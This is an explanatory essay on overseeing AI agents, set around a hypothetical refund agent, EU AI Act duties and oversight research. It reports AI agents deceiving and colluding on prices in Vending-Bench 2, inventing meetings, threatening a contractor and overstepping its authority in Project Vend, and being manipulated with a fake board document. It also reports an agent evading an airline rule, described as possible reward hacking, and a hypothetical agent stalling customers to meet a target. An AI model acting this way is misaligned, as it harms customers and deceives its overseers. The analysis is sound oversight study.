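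Microsoft counts governance as a component of observability, but later in the same article it seems to treat the two as separate. It writes that "Observability alone cannot answer every question" and recommends coupling observability with governance.

Whether a shop has oversight depends more on what it has set up around a product than on the product's name. If the product applies the current rules, draws on the relevant context and can block a payment, and if someone at the shop is responsible for its verdicts, the shop has oversight, even if the product is sold as "observability". If the product only adds scores to a dashboard, the shop has graded traces but no oversight.

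### Monitorability

AI safety researchers use a related term, "monitorability". UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is "functioning as intended", from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), also from AISI, calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

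The words "intended" and "undesirable" give the definition a standard that observability in Kálmán's sense does not have. Monitorability is also less demanding in one respect. Control theorists speak of "functional observability" when an engineer needs to recover only some function of a system's state. Similarly, a supervisor can catch an improper refund without reconstructing everything that went on inside the refund agent, as long as the evidence is good enough to distinguish improper refunds from proper ones.

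A full set of traces doesn't guarantee even that. If an agent's misconduct leaves the same records as its good conduct, the agent can be highly observable but hard to monitor. The difficulty depends partly on what the monitor can see. Someone reading one trace at a time would miss the split claim, while someone comparing all the traces for the account could catch it easily. The shop can therefore make the same agent easier to monitor by giving the monitor more context.

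Records can also be incomplete or wrong. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Even if an agent is highly monitorable, meaning that a monitor could catch its misconduct, the shop still has to assign someone to watch for misconduct and decide what that person may do when they find it.

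## What makes oversight more than watching

If the shop puts the refund agent's traces on a screen, customer-service staff can watch the agent all day. To oversee it, the shop also needs a standard, judgement in context, an assigned supervisor and the power to intervene.

### Taking the parts away

Without a standard, staff make up their own. The customer who got $180 back for the headphones had already received three refunds in 90 days. Suppose the shop has never decided how many refunds are too many. The morning clerk stops such payments and the evening clerk lets them through, so whether the customer gets the money depends on who is working. Both clerks pay attention and both can stop a payment, but nobody can say which of them is right.

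The standard doesn't have to be a number. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight, people intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. The shop could rely on its clerks' experience to recognize suspicious patterns, provided it tells them that the goal is to stop fraud without driving away honest customers.

A program that only compares each payment with the agent's two limits has a standard and can block payments, but it lacks judgement in context. It would pass all three parts of the $540 claim, because each part is under $200, and it would block the refund 45 days after delivery, which the shop's Christmas extension allowed. To get both cases right, a supervisor has to check the account's other claims and the shop's current policies as well as the payment itself.

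Suppose alerts about suspicious refunds go to a mailbox shared by customer service and the fraud team, and each team assumes the other reads it. Gaube and colleagues call oversight "deliberate" because an organisation has to appoint people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. Even naming people may not be enough. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

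Finally, suppose the overseer has no power to intervene. On the morning the shop cuts its refund limit to $150, an analyst notices at ten that the agent is still applying the old limit. The analyst can read every trace but can't pause the agent or change its instructions, and the manager who can is on a flight until two. By then the agent has handled about 1,100 more requests. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control, because they make people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

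A supervisor can oversee an agent without having power over every payment. Someone who reviews the week's refunds each Friday cannot stop a bad refund made on Monday, but can change the agent's instructions for the following week or withdraw the agent. A consultant who can only offer advice has no such power, unless the shop has committed to acting on it.

### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop. Supervisors monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and act on that decision. They then go back to monitoring to see what happened.

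They treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection. A supervisor gathers cues, such as a third refund in 90 days, until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. How much is enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a refund is improper, M the cost of paying an improper refund and H the cost of holding up a proper one. If a clerk then decides the held refunds correctly, holding a refund is the cheaper choice on average when

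p × M > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + M)

If an improper refund costs the shop $180 and a delay to an honest customer costs $20 in staff time and goodwill, the supervisor should hold any refund with more than a 10% chance of being improper. If the delay also costs $180, because the customer never comes back, the threshold rises to 50%. Better traces can improve the estimate of how likely a refund is to be improper, but the shop has to decide what an honest customer's goodwill is worth.

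Monitoring can fail if a warning arrives after the money has gone, or if a clerk misses it among 500 others. A clerk who sees the customer's three earlier refunds may also suspect fraud because they don't know that the shop had sold the customer items from a faulty batch. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether supervisors notice it and whether they interpret it correctly.

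For intervention, they ask whether the supervisor can act and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. A clerk may understand the problem but lack permission to stop a bad refund. Or the clerk may have permission, but the only switch turns off refunds for every customer, which would do more harm than the bad refund.

Different interventions need different people and timescales, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the refund example, they would work like this:

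- In **real-time oversight**, a clerk holds, changes or overrides a single refund before it does harm.
- In **systemic oversight**, an analyst looks for patterns across thousands of refunds and has the agent's instructions, its model or the surrounding procedures changed.
- In **compliance oversight**, a compliance officer enforces the shop's legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering a change after customers complain that the agent refused refunds they were legally owed.

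One person in a small shop might fill all of these roles. People in one layer can pass problems to another. A clerk who sees the agent apply the old $200 limit can hold that refund, but someone who controls the instructions has to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

The layers partly overlap. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their hospital example a compliance officer uses patient reports to require that a model be retrained, which would be much slower. Compliance oversight seems to differ from the other layers more in whose rules it enforces than in its speed.

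### What makes a supervisor effective

A shop can have all four parts and still get poor oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person is effective in the role if and only if they have:

- **causal power**, the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to their goals;
- **epistemic access**, an adequate understanding of the system, its situation and the likely effects of stepping in;
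- **self-control**, the ability to act autonomously and keep their attention on the task;
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that they want to do the job well.

A supervisor needs causal power to intervene and epistemic access to judge in context. Self-control and fitting intentions depend more on the person and their working conditions. If the shop pays clerks for each held refund they clear, a clerk with perfect information and a working stop button still has a reason to approve everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but notes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

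Sterz and colleagues' conditions are for human overseers, and the last two are harder to apply to an AI supervisor. A judge model, an AI model used to evaluate another system's actions, doesn't get bored, but the shop would still need to know what the model's developer had trained it to favour.

Gaube and colleagues instead assess effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A clerk who meets all four conditions prevents no harm in a month when the agent makes no mistakes. A clerk who rejects held refunds at random will stop some fraud by luck, while also turning away honest customers. The shop can use the four conditions to design the job, but it needs to look at results to find out whether the design works.

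How much a supervisor can achieve also varies. The least demanding form of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because the person has to notice that something is wrong. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person and the system do better together than either would alone. A clerk who takes over the claims the refund agent cannot handle may be useful without catching any errors the agent missed.

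Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In each case it helped clarify people's responsibilities and the support they needed. The researchers tested whether people could use the framework but did not measure whether oversight designed with it reduces harm.

### Setting the terms before the run

The refund agent receives a request about every thirteen seconds. The shop would gain little from the agent if a clerk had to approve each decision, but harmful patterns could continue for weeks if an analyst looked only at monthly totals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents in general create this dilemma for "reactive" oversight, in which people respond to what a system has done or is about to do.

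Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons: the slot is taken, the topic is minor or the person is unfamiliar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent disproportionately turns away students seeking supervision. The research leader would object to that pattern, but it isn't visible in any single refusal.

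Baum and colleagues propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person who delegates the work sets out beforehand what the agent should respect. They call this document a normative agenda and give it four kinds of content. For the refund agent, it might include:

- **Purposes:** pay customers what the shop owes them, keep honest customers and stop fraud, with guidance on which comes first when they conflict.
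- **Authorisation boundaries:** refund up to $200 within 30 days of delivery, and do not waive a return for items worth more than $50.
- **Considerations:** reasons that bear on cases the rules don't settle, such as treating customers equally well whatever their command of English.
- **Escalation triggers:** pass the request to a clerk if the account has another open claim or the customer disputes the delivery date.

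The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the person who set it inspects what happened and revises the agenda for the next round. The shop might read the trace of the headphones refund, realise for the first time that it has a view on waiving returns, and add the $50 rule. Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specification, runtime and inspection a spiral, because each round should leave the agenda clearer.

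The engineer Thomas Sheridan described how a person supervising automated machinery plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. As automation increases, monitoring every step becomes less practical, so supervisors do more of their useful work before the task, by planning and teaching, and after it, by learning from the result.

Managers already delegate to employees in a similar way, by setting goals and reviewing results. But employees also pick up unwritten expectations through training and conversation, and managers can ask them whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably with an AI agent, so more of the expectations have to be explicit.

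An agenda also makes real-time review practical. If its triggers sent 5% of requests to clerks, who spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a month. Two people could do that work, whereas reading every request would take forty.

Baum and colleagues count writing instructions in advance as oversight, rather than just part of designing the agent, because the same person continues to inspect the agent's conduct and revise the instructions. That seems right, but it makes inspection essential, so an organization that writes excellent instructions and never reads a trace has configured its agent without overseeing it.

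Anticipation is also weakest against new problems. Before the first split claim, the shop may not have thought to make a second open claim a trigger. In that case the agent would pay all $540, and inspection could only prevent a repeat. Baum and colleagues accept that reactive oversight is still necessary, and they intend their triggers to start it.

Baum and colleagues' proposal is technically demanding. The agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, people must be able to compare the agent's runs with it, and revisions must take effect quickly and reliably. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it meets these requirements. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the question of how far current systems can meet the requirements to future research.

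### Whether any measurement is enough

The US study of monitoring by Rao and colleagues shows how much of the work falls short of oversight. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring, each with its own question:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
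- **Operational:** does it provide consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant regulations and directives?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, which includes a count of tokens as well as a judge model's score for a refund. Their definition covers both recording what an agent did and judging it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply by defining monitoring as observing a system against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms.

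The broad definition does less to blur the distinction between monitoring and oversight. Neither blocking a payment nor giving a clerk the authority to block it is a measurement. Even if monitoring covers every record and score, oversight still requires someone to be responsible for acting on them. The breadth suited the study's purpose of collecting problems from a field without settled terms, but it is less suitable for a contract. If a vendor promises to "monitor" the refund agent, the shop should ask who will look at the results and what they can do about them.

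Some of the workshop participants had noticed the same gap. One said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly, and "what to do with that information". Others said they often didn't know what to monitor, or lacked standards to monitor against. These are anonymous remarks taken from notes, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) measured a similar gap in public documents about agents. They examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these 63, 37 clearly described the traces an agent leaves. Only six clearly described where a person or policy could stop the agent, two how to recover from a wrong action, and one how people could challenge what the agent did.

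The sample is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish. Still, a buyer who relied on these documents would learn far more about how to reconstruct a bad refund than about how to prevent or reverse one. Shi and DiFranzo worry that detailed records can make it seem acceptable to let an agent act alone, while leaving users to find and prove its mistakes when it is too late to intervene.

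### Guardrails, audits and incident response

A guardrail is a technical limit on what an agent can do, such as code that rejects any payment above $200. A person uses judgement to choose the limit, and the code then applies it to every case. This works well for simple rules because code doesn't tire or make exceptions for persuasive customers. But a guardrail cannot detect when its limit is out of date. Baum and colleagues treat guardrails as one way to put an agenda into effect, so the shop still needs someone to decide what the limits should be and whether they are working.

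The boundary is less clear when the check is an AI model. Suppose a judge model reads each proposed refund together with the account's other claims and the current policy, and blocks any refund it finds improper. This model judges in context and can intervene, so if the shop has assigned it that job, it acts as a supervisor in the sense used here. Gaube and colleagues, however, would count it only as technology that supports human oversight. A model that only screens messages for banned words is a guardrail.

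An auditor examines a period or a sample of work and reports on it. For example, an auditor might check 500 refunds from the last quarter and find that 12 broke the rules. Auditors can often spend more time on each case than a supervisor, and they can also examine the supervision itself, for instance by checking whether clerks really read the refunds they approved. But an auditor usually hands over findings for others to act on, long after the refunds were paid. If the shop had audits but no supervisor, the agent could repeat the same mistake from one audit to the next.

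**Incident response** begins when someone discovers that something has gone wrong. After the mistake over the $150 limit, the shop would pause the agent, correct its instructions, find the refunds that exceeded the limit and decide whether to let customers keep the money. Shi and DiFranzo contrast research on incidents with their own approach, in which they look at an earlier stage and examine whether anyone could have stopped or redirected the action. A supervisor may discover an incident and start the response, but on most days the job is to deal with problems before they become incidents and to confirm the refunds that are acceptable.

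All of these depend on when people get involved. Shi and DiFranzo point out that approval given after the payment is too late to count as consent. They also warn against asking for approval at every step, because people who approve constantly start doing so out of habit. They would focus people's attention on actions that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty or affect someone other than the user. The refund agent should therefore ask for approval just before the payment call, and only for refunds that meet one of those criteria.

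### Testing, observability and oversight compared

| | Testing before deployment | Observability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Is this version fit to release? | What did the agent do? | Is the agent doing what it should, and if not, what should happen? |
| **Object** | A version of the agent | The agent's runs | The agent's conduct in real cases, singly and as a pattern |
| **Evidence** | Results on invented, copied or replayed requests | Traces and other records | Records plus outside facts, such as current policy and customers' complaints |
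| **Standard** | Pass marks set in advance | None needed to reconstruct a run | The rules, norms and purposes that apply at the time |
| **Timing** | Before each release | During and after each run | Throughout use, with terms set beforehand and inspection afterwards |
| **Result** | Release, repair or reject | An account of what happened | A verdict and, if necessary, an intervention |
| **Typical failure** | The tests miss something that matters in use | The records omit a fact that someone needs | The supervisor misses the problem, sees it too late or cannot act |

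Each practice also informs the others. Supervisors need records to judge the agent's actions, and a fault they find in use can become a test for the next version. Test results can also show supervisors where to look. If the agent struggled in testing with refunds for orders with several items, the shop could send more of those refunds to a clerk.

### How EU law divides the work

The EU's AI Act covers these functions in different articles and assigns them partly to different companies. The relevant rules cover only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not handling refunds, so suppose the shop also buys an agent to screen applicants for its warehouse.

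Before use, the system must go through a conformity assessment under Article 43 to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. The vendor, as the provider, does the assessment itself or, for some systems, has an outside body do it.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum by the maker of a governance tool, summarises these as events relevant to risk.

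*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

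Article 26 of the Act requires the shop, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The shop must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, the shop must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use.

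*Article 72* in the same European Commission edition requires the provider, here the vendor, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The shop judges how the agent treats the shop's own applicants, while the vendor can look for faults across all its customers.

Articles 14 and 26 distinguish being able to oversee a system from actually overseeing it. If the vendor supplies a well-designed stop button and the shop appoints nobody to use it, the vendor may have met its duty but the shop has not. Both articles assign oversight to "natural persons". An AI supervisor could help those people, but the shop could not appoint it in their place.

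Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The postponement does not cover Articles 43 and 72, so they apply from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. They can have little practical effect so far, because both serve to check systems against requirements that are postponed, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed too. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

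If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Act does not settle how closely people must watch an agent. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that every consequential action by an agent needs a recorded decision to permit it, deny it or send it to a person. Its example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action could look harmless in a test, but together they could amount to stealing the data and removing the original.

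In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that the shop should first have to explain why it gave one agent all three permissions. Wehrung compares the proposal to regulating a bank by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. The toolmaker answers that banks score every transaction automatically and have people review only a small share. The toolmaker also argues that nobody can check the reasons for a permission without seeing how the agent used it.

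The toolmaker has a commercial or at least professional interest in the answer, and Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", not a decision on each action. For the screening agent, that could mean a person reviews each rejection before the applicant receives it, but nobody has to approve every search the agent makes of its own files.

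## Judging behaviour, compliance and organisational aims

A supervisor who opens the trace of the $180 refund can ask whether the agent behaved well, whether it followed the rules, and whether the refund served the purpose the shop bought the agent for. Usually the answers agree. When they don't, the supervisor has to know who set each standard and what evidence is relevant to it.

| | Behaviour | Compliance | Organisational aims |
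|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Honesty, care for the people affected, staying within the task | Law, contracts and internal rules | The purpose for which the organisation deployed the agent |
| **Source of the standard** | Everyday and professional norms, and the developer's guidance on how its model should act | Legislatures and courts, the parties to a contract, the shop's policy staff | The organisation's leadership |
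| **Who can state it** | Almost anyone in clear cases, experienced clerks in subtle ones | Lawyers and whoever is in charge of each policy | Managers and the people who run the process |
| **Evidence** | What the agent told people, compared with what it knew and did | The action, the rule in force that day and any related actions | Results over weeks or months, including costs that appear in no report on the agent |

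### Behaviour

Honesty is often the easiest part of behaviour to check. If an agent tells a customer that their bank rejected a refund, but the trace contains no payment call, a reviewer can see that the statement is false without looking up a policy. An agent that repeats a wrong delivery date from the shop's database has also misinformed the customer, but it had no way to know the date was wrong.

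The supervisor needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work "verifiable" only if people can check its success, compliance and important side effects without relying on the model's account. For example, if the agent writes that money is on its way, the supervisor should check the payment company's records.

Care is harder to define. Experienced clerks may recognise careless treatment that they would struggle to describe in a policy. An agent shows care by warning a customer that accepting a refund will end the warranty, even if no rule requires the warning. An agent that searches old orders for personal details it doesn't need goes beyond its task.

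### Compliance

Some rules apply to one action at a time. Others apply to a total, an order of events or a pattern, and an agent can break them through a series of actions that are each allowed. Write a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for the refunds an account receives in one day. The shop's payment limit tests each refund separately:

aᵢ ≤ $200

Suppose the shop also says that no account may receive more than $200 a day without a clerk's approval. That rule tests the sum:

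a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ $200

The refunds in the split claim each pass the payment limit but together fail the daily rule.

If the shop requires the agent to look up an account before paying, making the same two tool calls in reverse order breaks the rule. Whether the agent breaks a ban on discrimination can depend on a pattern across thousands of customers. No single request for photographs of the fault looks wrong, even if the agent asks 60% of customers with foreign names and 20% of everyone else.

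A log in which a program has marked every action "permitted" doesn't prove compliance, because the program may, for instance, have applied an old limit. According to *Article 14 at runtime*, software can supply records as evidence that a company complied, but it cannot decide whether the company did.

### Aims and the targets that stand in for them

The shop wants to keep honest customers and stop fraud. It can't measure either directly, because it doesn't know which claims are true or who would have come back. So it measures things that usually go along with success, such as cost per request, customer ratings and the share of requests the agent settles without a clerk.

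These targets are useful until the agent finds a way to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. If managers adjust its instructions every week and keep whatever lowers the cost per request, they will keep harmful methods along with good ones.

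Judging an agent by a single target can miss misconduct, as Vending-Bench 2 shows. In this simulation by Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, a model starts with $500, runs a vending business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a record $8,017, compared with a previous best of $5,478. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026), a short summary of the developer's own report, lists price collusion, deception and false claims among the model's problems. The score did not take into account how the model made its money. No real customer lost anything in the simulation, but a real shopkeeper who colluded on prices could face prosecution.

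*Why Business Alignment Is the Guardian Agent Category That Matters Most*, a commentary on products that supervise agents, reports one vendor's view that the most dangerous failures are agents pursuing the wrong outcome for weeks before anyone notices. It adds that only the people who designed a business process can tell when the output is wrong. The commentary promotes that vendor and offers no figures. Its point about expertise is plausible, since an engineer looking at fast, error-free refunds would have little reason to worry. But "only" goes too far, because customers still waiting for their money may notice before anyone in the shop does.

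### Three refunds that divide the standards

A customer asks for a $60 refund on a kettle 34 days after delivery. The kettle works, but the customer has been in hospital and only just opened the parcel. The agent pays. This was considerate, and the shop may gain more in loyalty than it lost on the kettle. But the agent also broke the shop's 30-day rule and gave away money without authority, so being considerate conflicted with staying within its task. If it entered a false delivery date to get the payment through, it was also dishonest, and the shop can no longer trust its records. The agent could have been both kind and compliant by passing the request to a clerk with authority to make exceptions.

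Suppose the law lets a shop decide whether to refund working goods that a customer no longer wants, and the shop's policy says that its agent "may" pay a refund within 30 days. The agent refuses every such request. It is polite, gives its true reason and breaks no rule, but honest customers who had expected some flexibility shop elsewhere. A supervisor reading one trace would find nothing to object to, but would see the problem immediately in the approval rate if clerks used to grant 80% of these requests and the agent grants none.

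**An agent that meets its cost target by wearing customers down.** Managers ask for a lower cost per request. The agent begins asking customers with faulty goods for one more photograph, then another, then a third. Take 1,000 customers with valid claims averaging $60, and suppose that 15% of those remaining give up at each request. The share who get their money is

0.85³ ≈ 0.614

so about 386 customers give up, and the shop saves 386 × $60 = $23,160. If half of them never buy from the shop again, and each would have brought in $200 of future profit, the shop loses 193 × $200 = $38,600. The saving appears in the monthly report on the agent, and the loss doesn't.

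Every request for a photograph may be within the agent's written instructions. But if the agent already had enough evidence, the requests are a pretext, and if the law entitles these customers to their money, the delay may be illegal. A supervisor who checks only the target and the written instructions would miss both problems.

### Which standard should prevail

The law comes first, because the shop cannot authorise its agent to do something the shop itself is not allowed to do. The agent should also be honest with customers, even where the law would tolerate a misleading answer, because customers never agreed to let the shop deceive them. Within those limits the shop can set whatever rules it likes, and the agent follows the shop's aims where the rules leave a choice.

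Internal rules and aims are harder to rank, because the shop adopted the 30-day rule only to serve its aims. Refusing the kettle refund can therefore look pointless, but the supervisor may not know why the shop chose 30 days. Perhaps the supplier stops accepting returns after that. If the agent applies rules only when it agrees with them, managers can no longer use the rules to predict what it will do. The supervisor should therefore apply the rule, use any power to make exceptions, and tell whoever is in charge of the policy that it is turning away good customers.

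Most refunds can wait for that person, because the shop can pay tomorrow but may never recover money paid by mistake. When waiting would do harm, as for a passenger whose flight leaves in an hour, the company must already have given someone on duty the authority to make exceptions.

Remy Wehrung replied to the post on Article 14 by asking who had justified the agent's permissions. Wehrung holds the people who set the economic incentives around an agent accountable as well, because an agent "does not originate purpose". That seems right for the agent that wore customers down. A supervisor can stop the requests for photographs, but the manager who set a cost target without looking at abandoned claims should be accountable for it.

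### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 describes the first month of a trial in which an AI agent ran a real vending business in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was nicknamed Claudius, and its shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff of Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

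The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of the metal cubes that it sold below cost. Other mistakes were smaller but just as odd:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
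- It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although one of them reminded it that they made up "99%" of its customers. It announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

These all failed to serve the aim. None broke a law or an instruction that Anthropic has published, and a supervisor who checked only for violations would have passed them all.

Claudius also behaved badly in ways unrelated to profit. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security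 team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team, which never happened. Anthropic could not explain what set off the episode. Yet Claudius also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances, so a single grade would not describe even its behaviour accurately.

Anthropic reported the second phase in December in *Project Vend* (2025). The company used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

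Anthropic added a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, which set Claudius goals, such as selling 100 items in a week, and received its reports. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. A chart of discounts would show this improvement but not that Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both gave up the revenue entirely. Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

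The manager agent was not much better than the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, at keeping to the aims of the business. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The company gives more credit to procedures, especially making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and employees grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say exactly how much any one change contributed.

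Neither agent reliably knew the law, and making Claudius more profitable would not necessarily have fixed this. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" Cash cancelled the plan after a colleague told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts in the United States. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

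Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the system. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) says they talked the agent into giving away all its inventory. The reporters also produced a fake board document suspending Cash's powers, and Cash accepted it. Most customers will not try as hard as journalists looking for a story, but a real refund agent will meet some who do and who want to keep the money.

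Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. It handed a café in Stockholm to an agent called Mona, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports a promising start. In San Francisco, another agent, Luna, runs a shop that loses money but has satisfied employees, according to Schäfer's German report *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (September 2026). Whether the shop counts as a failure depends on whether Andon Labs opened it to earn a profit or to learn how an AI manager treats people.

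In August, Luna became the first AI manager at the shop to bring about a worker's dismissal. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna repeatedly warned the worker and recommended the dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. The lateness gave Luna a business reason to act, but the reviewers also had to consider whether Luna had followed the shop's rules and treated the worker fairly, neither of which they could judge from the attendance figures alone.

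### The airline's cheapest ticket

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case in which people still disagree about whether an agent did anything wrong. The case came from a run of its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on τ²-bench, Sierra's test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline policy prohibits changes to flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest class, but allows all passengers, including those in basic economy, to change cabin if they keep the same flights.

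A distressed customer wanted to travel two days later. Opus 4.5 noted that it couldn't modify a basic economy flight, but reasoned that the policy allowed it to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin and then change the flights. It recognised that the customer would pay more, and called the plan "a legitimate path within the policy!" The benchmark's answer key required a refusal, so the model failed the task.

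Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* defends the solution as insightful and legitimate, but concedes that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking (gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way). Anthropic's longer safety report on the model is more cautious, saying that the model repeatedly followed the policy's wording while defeating its apparent intent, seemingly out of empathy. When one customer needed to travel after a death in the family, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking." In some runs it cancelled and rebooked instead, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

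There is a good case for marking the model wrong. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because passengers give up the right to change their plans. A clerk might get around the rule as a favour to one grieving passenger, but an agent that offers the same route to everyone in effect abolishes the rule, and the airline it works for never agreed to that. The safety report also mentions that the agent could move passengers back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flight. A passenger who does that seems to be using the upgrade only to get around the restriction.

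One argument for the model is that the airline's written rules expressly allow both steps. Another is that the passenger pays for the upgrade, so the airline may gain. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the safety report, thezvi argues that the behaviour is aligned unless someone has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules, and adds that human agents have done the same for him. He says an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule. When he asked other models, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all answered in the airline's favour. Opus 4.5's answer described the decision as difficult but leaned towards the customer.

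The benchmark's own answers weaken the case for failing the model. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same policy and found two defensible readings. "Without changing the flights" could be a condition on changing cabin, or it could describe what a cabin change is. The policy also doesn't say whether a ticket keeps its basic economy restrictions after an upgrade. In one task the answer key called for upgrading and then changing the flights, while in another it treated the same steps as a failure. Three models tried the first task four times each, and only one of the 12 runs passed. Three of the other 11 reached the right final booking but failed because they made both changes in a single call.

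Sierra has since revised the tasks but not the policy. One customer now asks for the upgrade, and the other refuses any upgrade. Cao calls these opposite answers to the same question. That seems too strong, because both would follow from Cao's proposed rule that the agent should not suggest an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer asks for it. However, the policy still does not state that rule.

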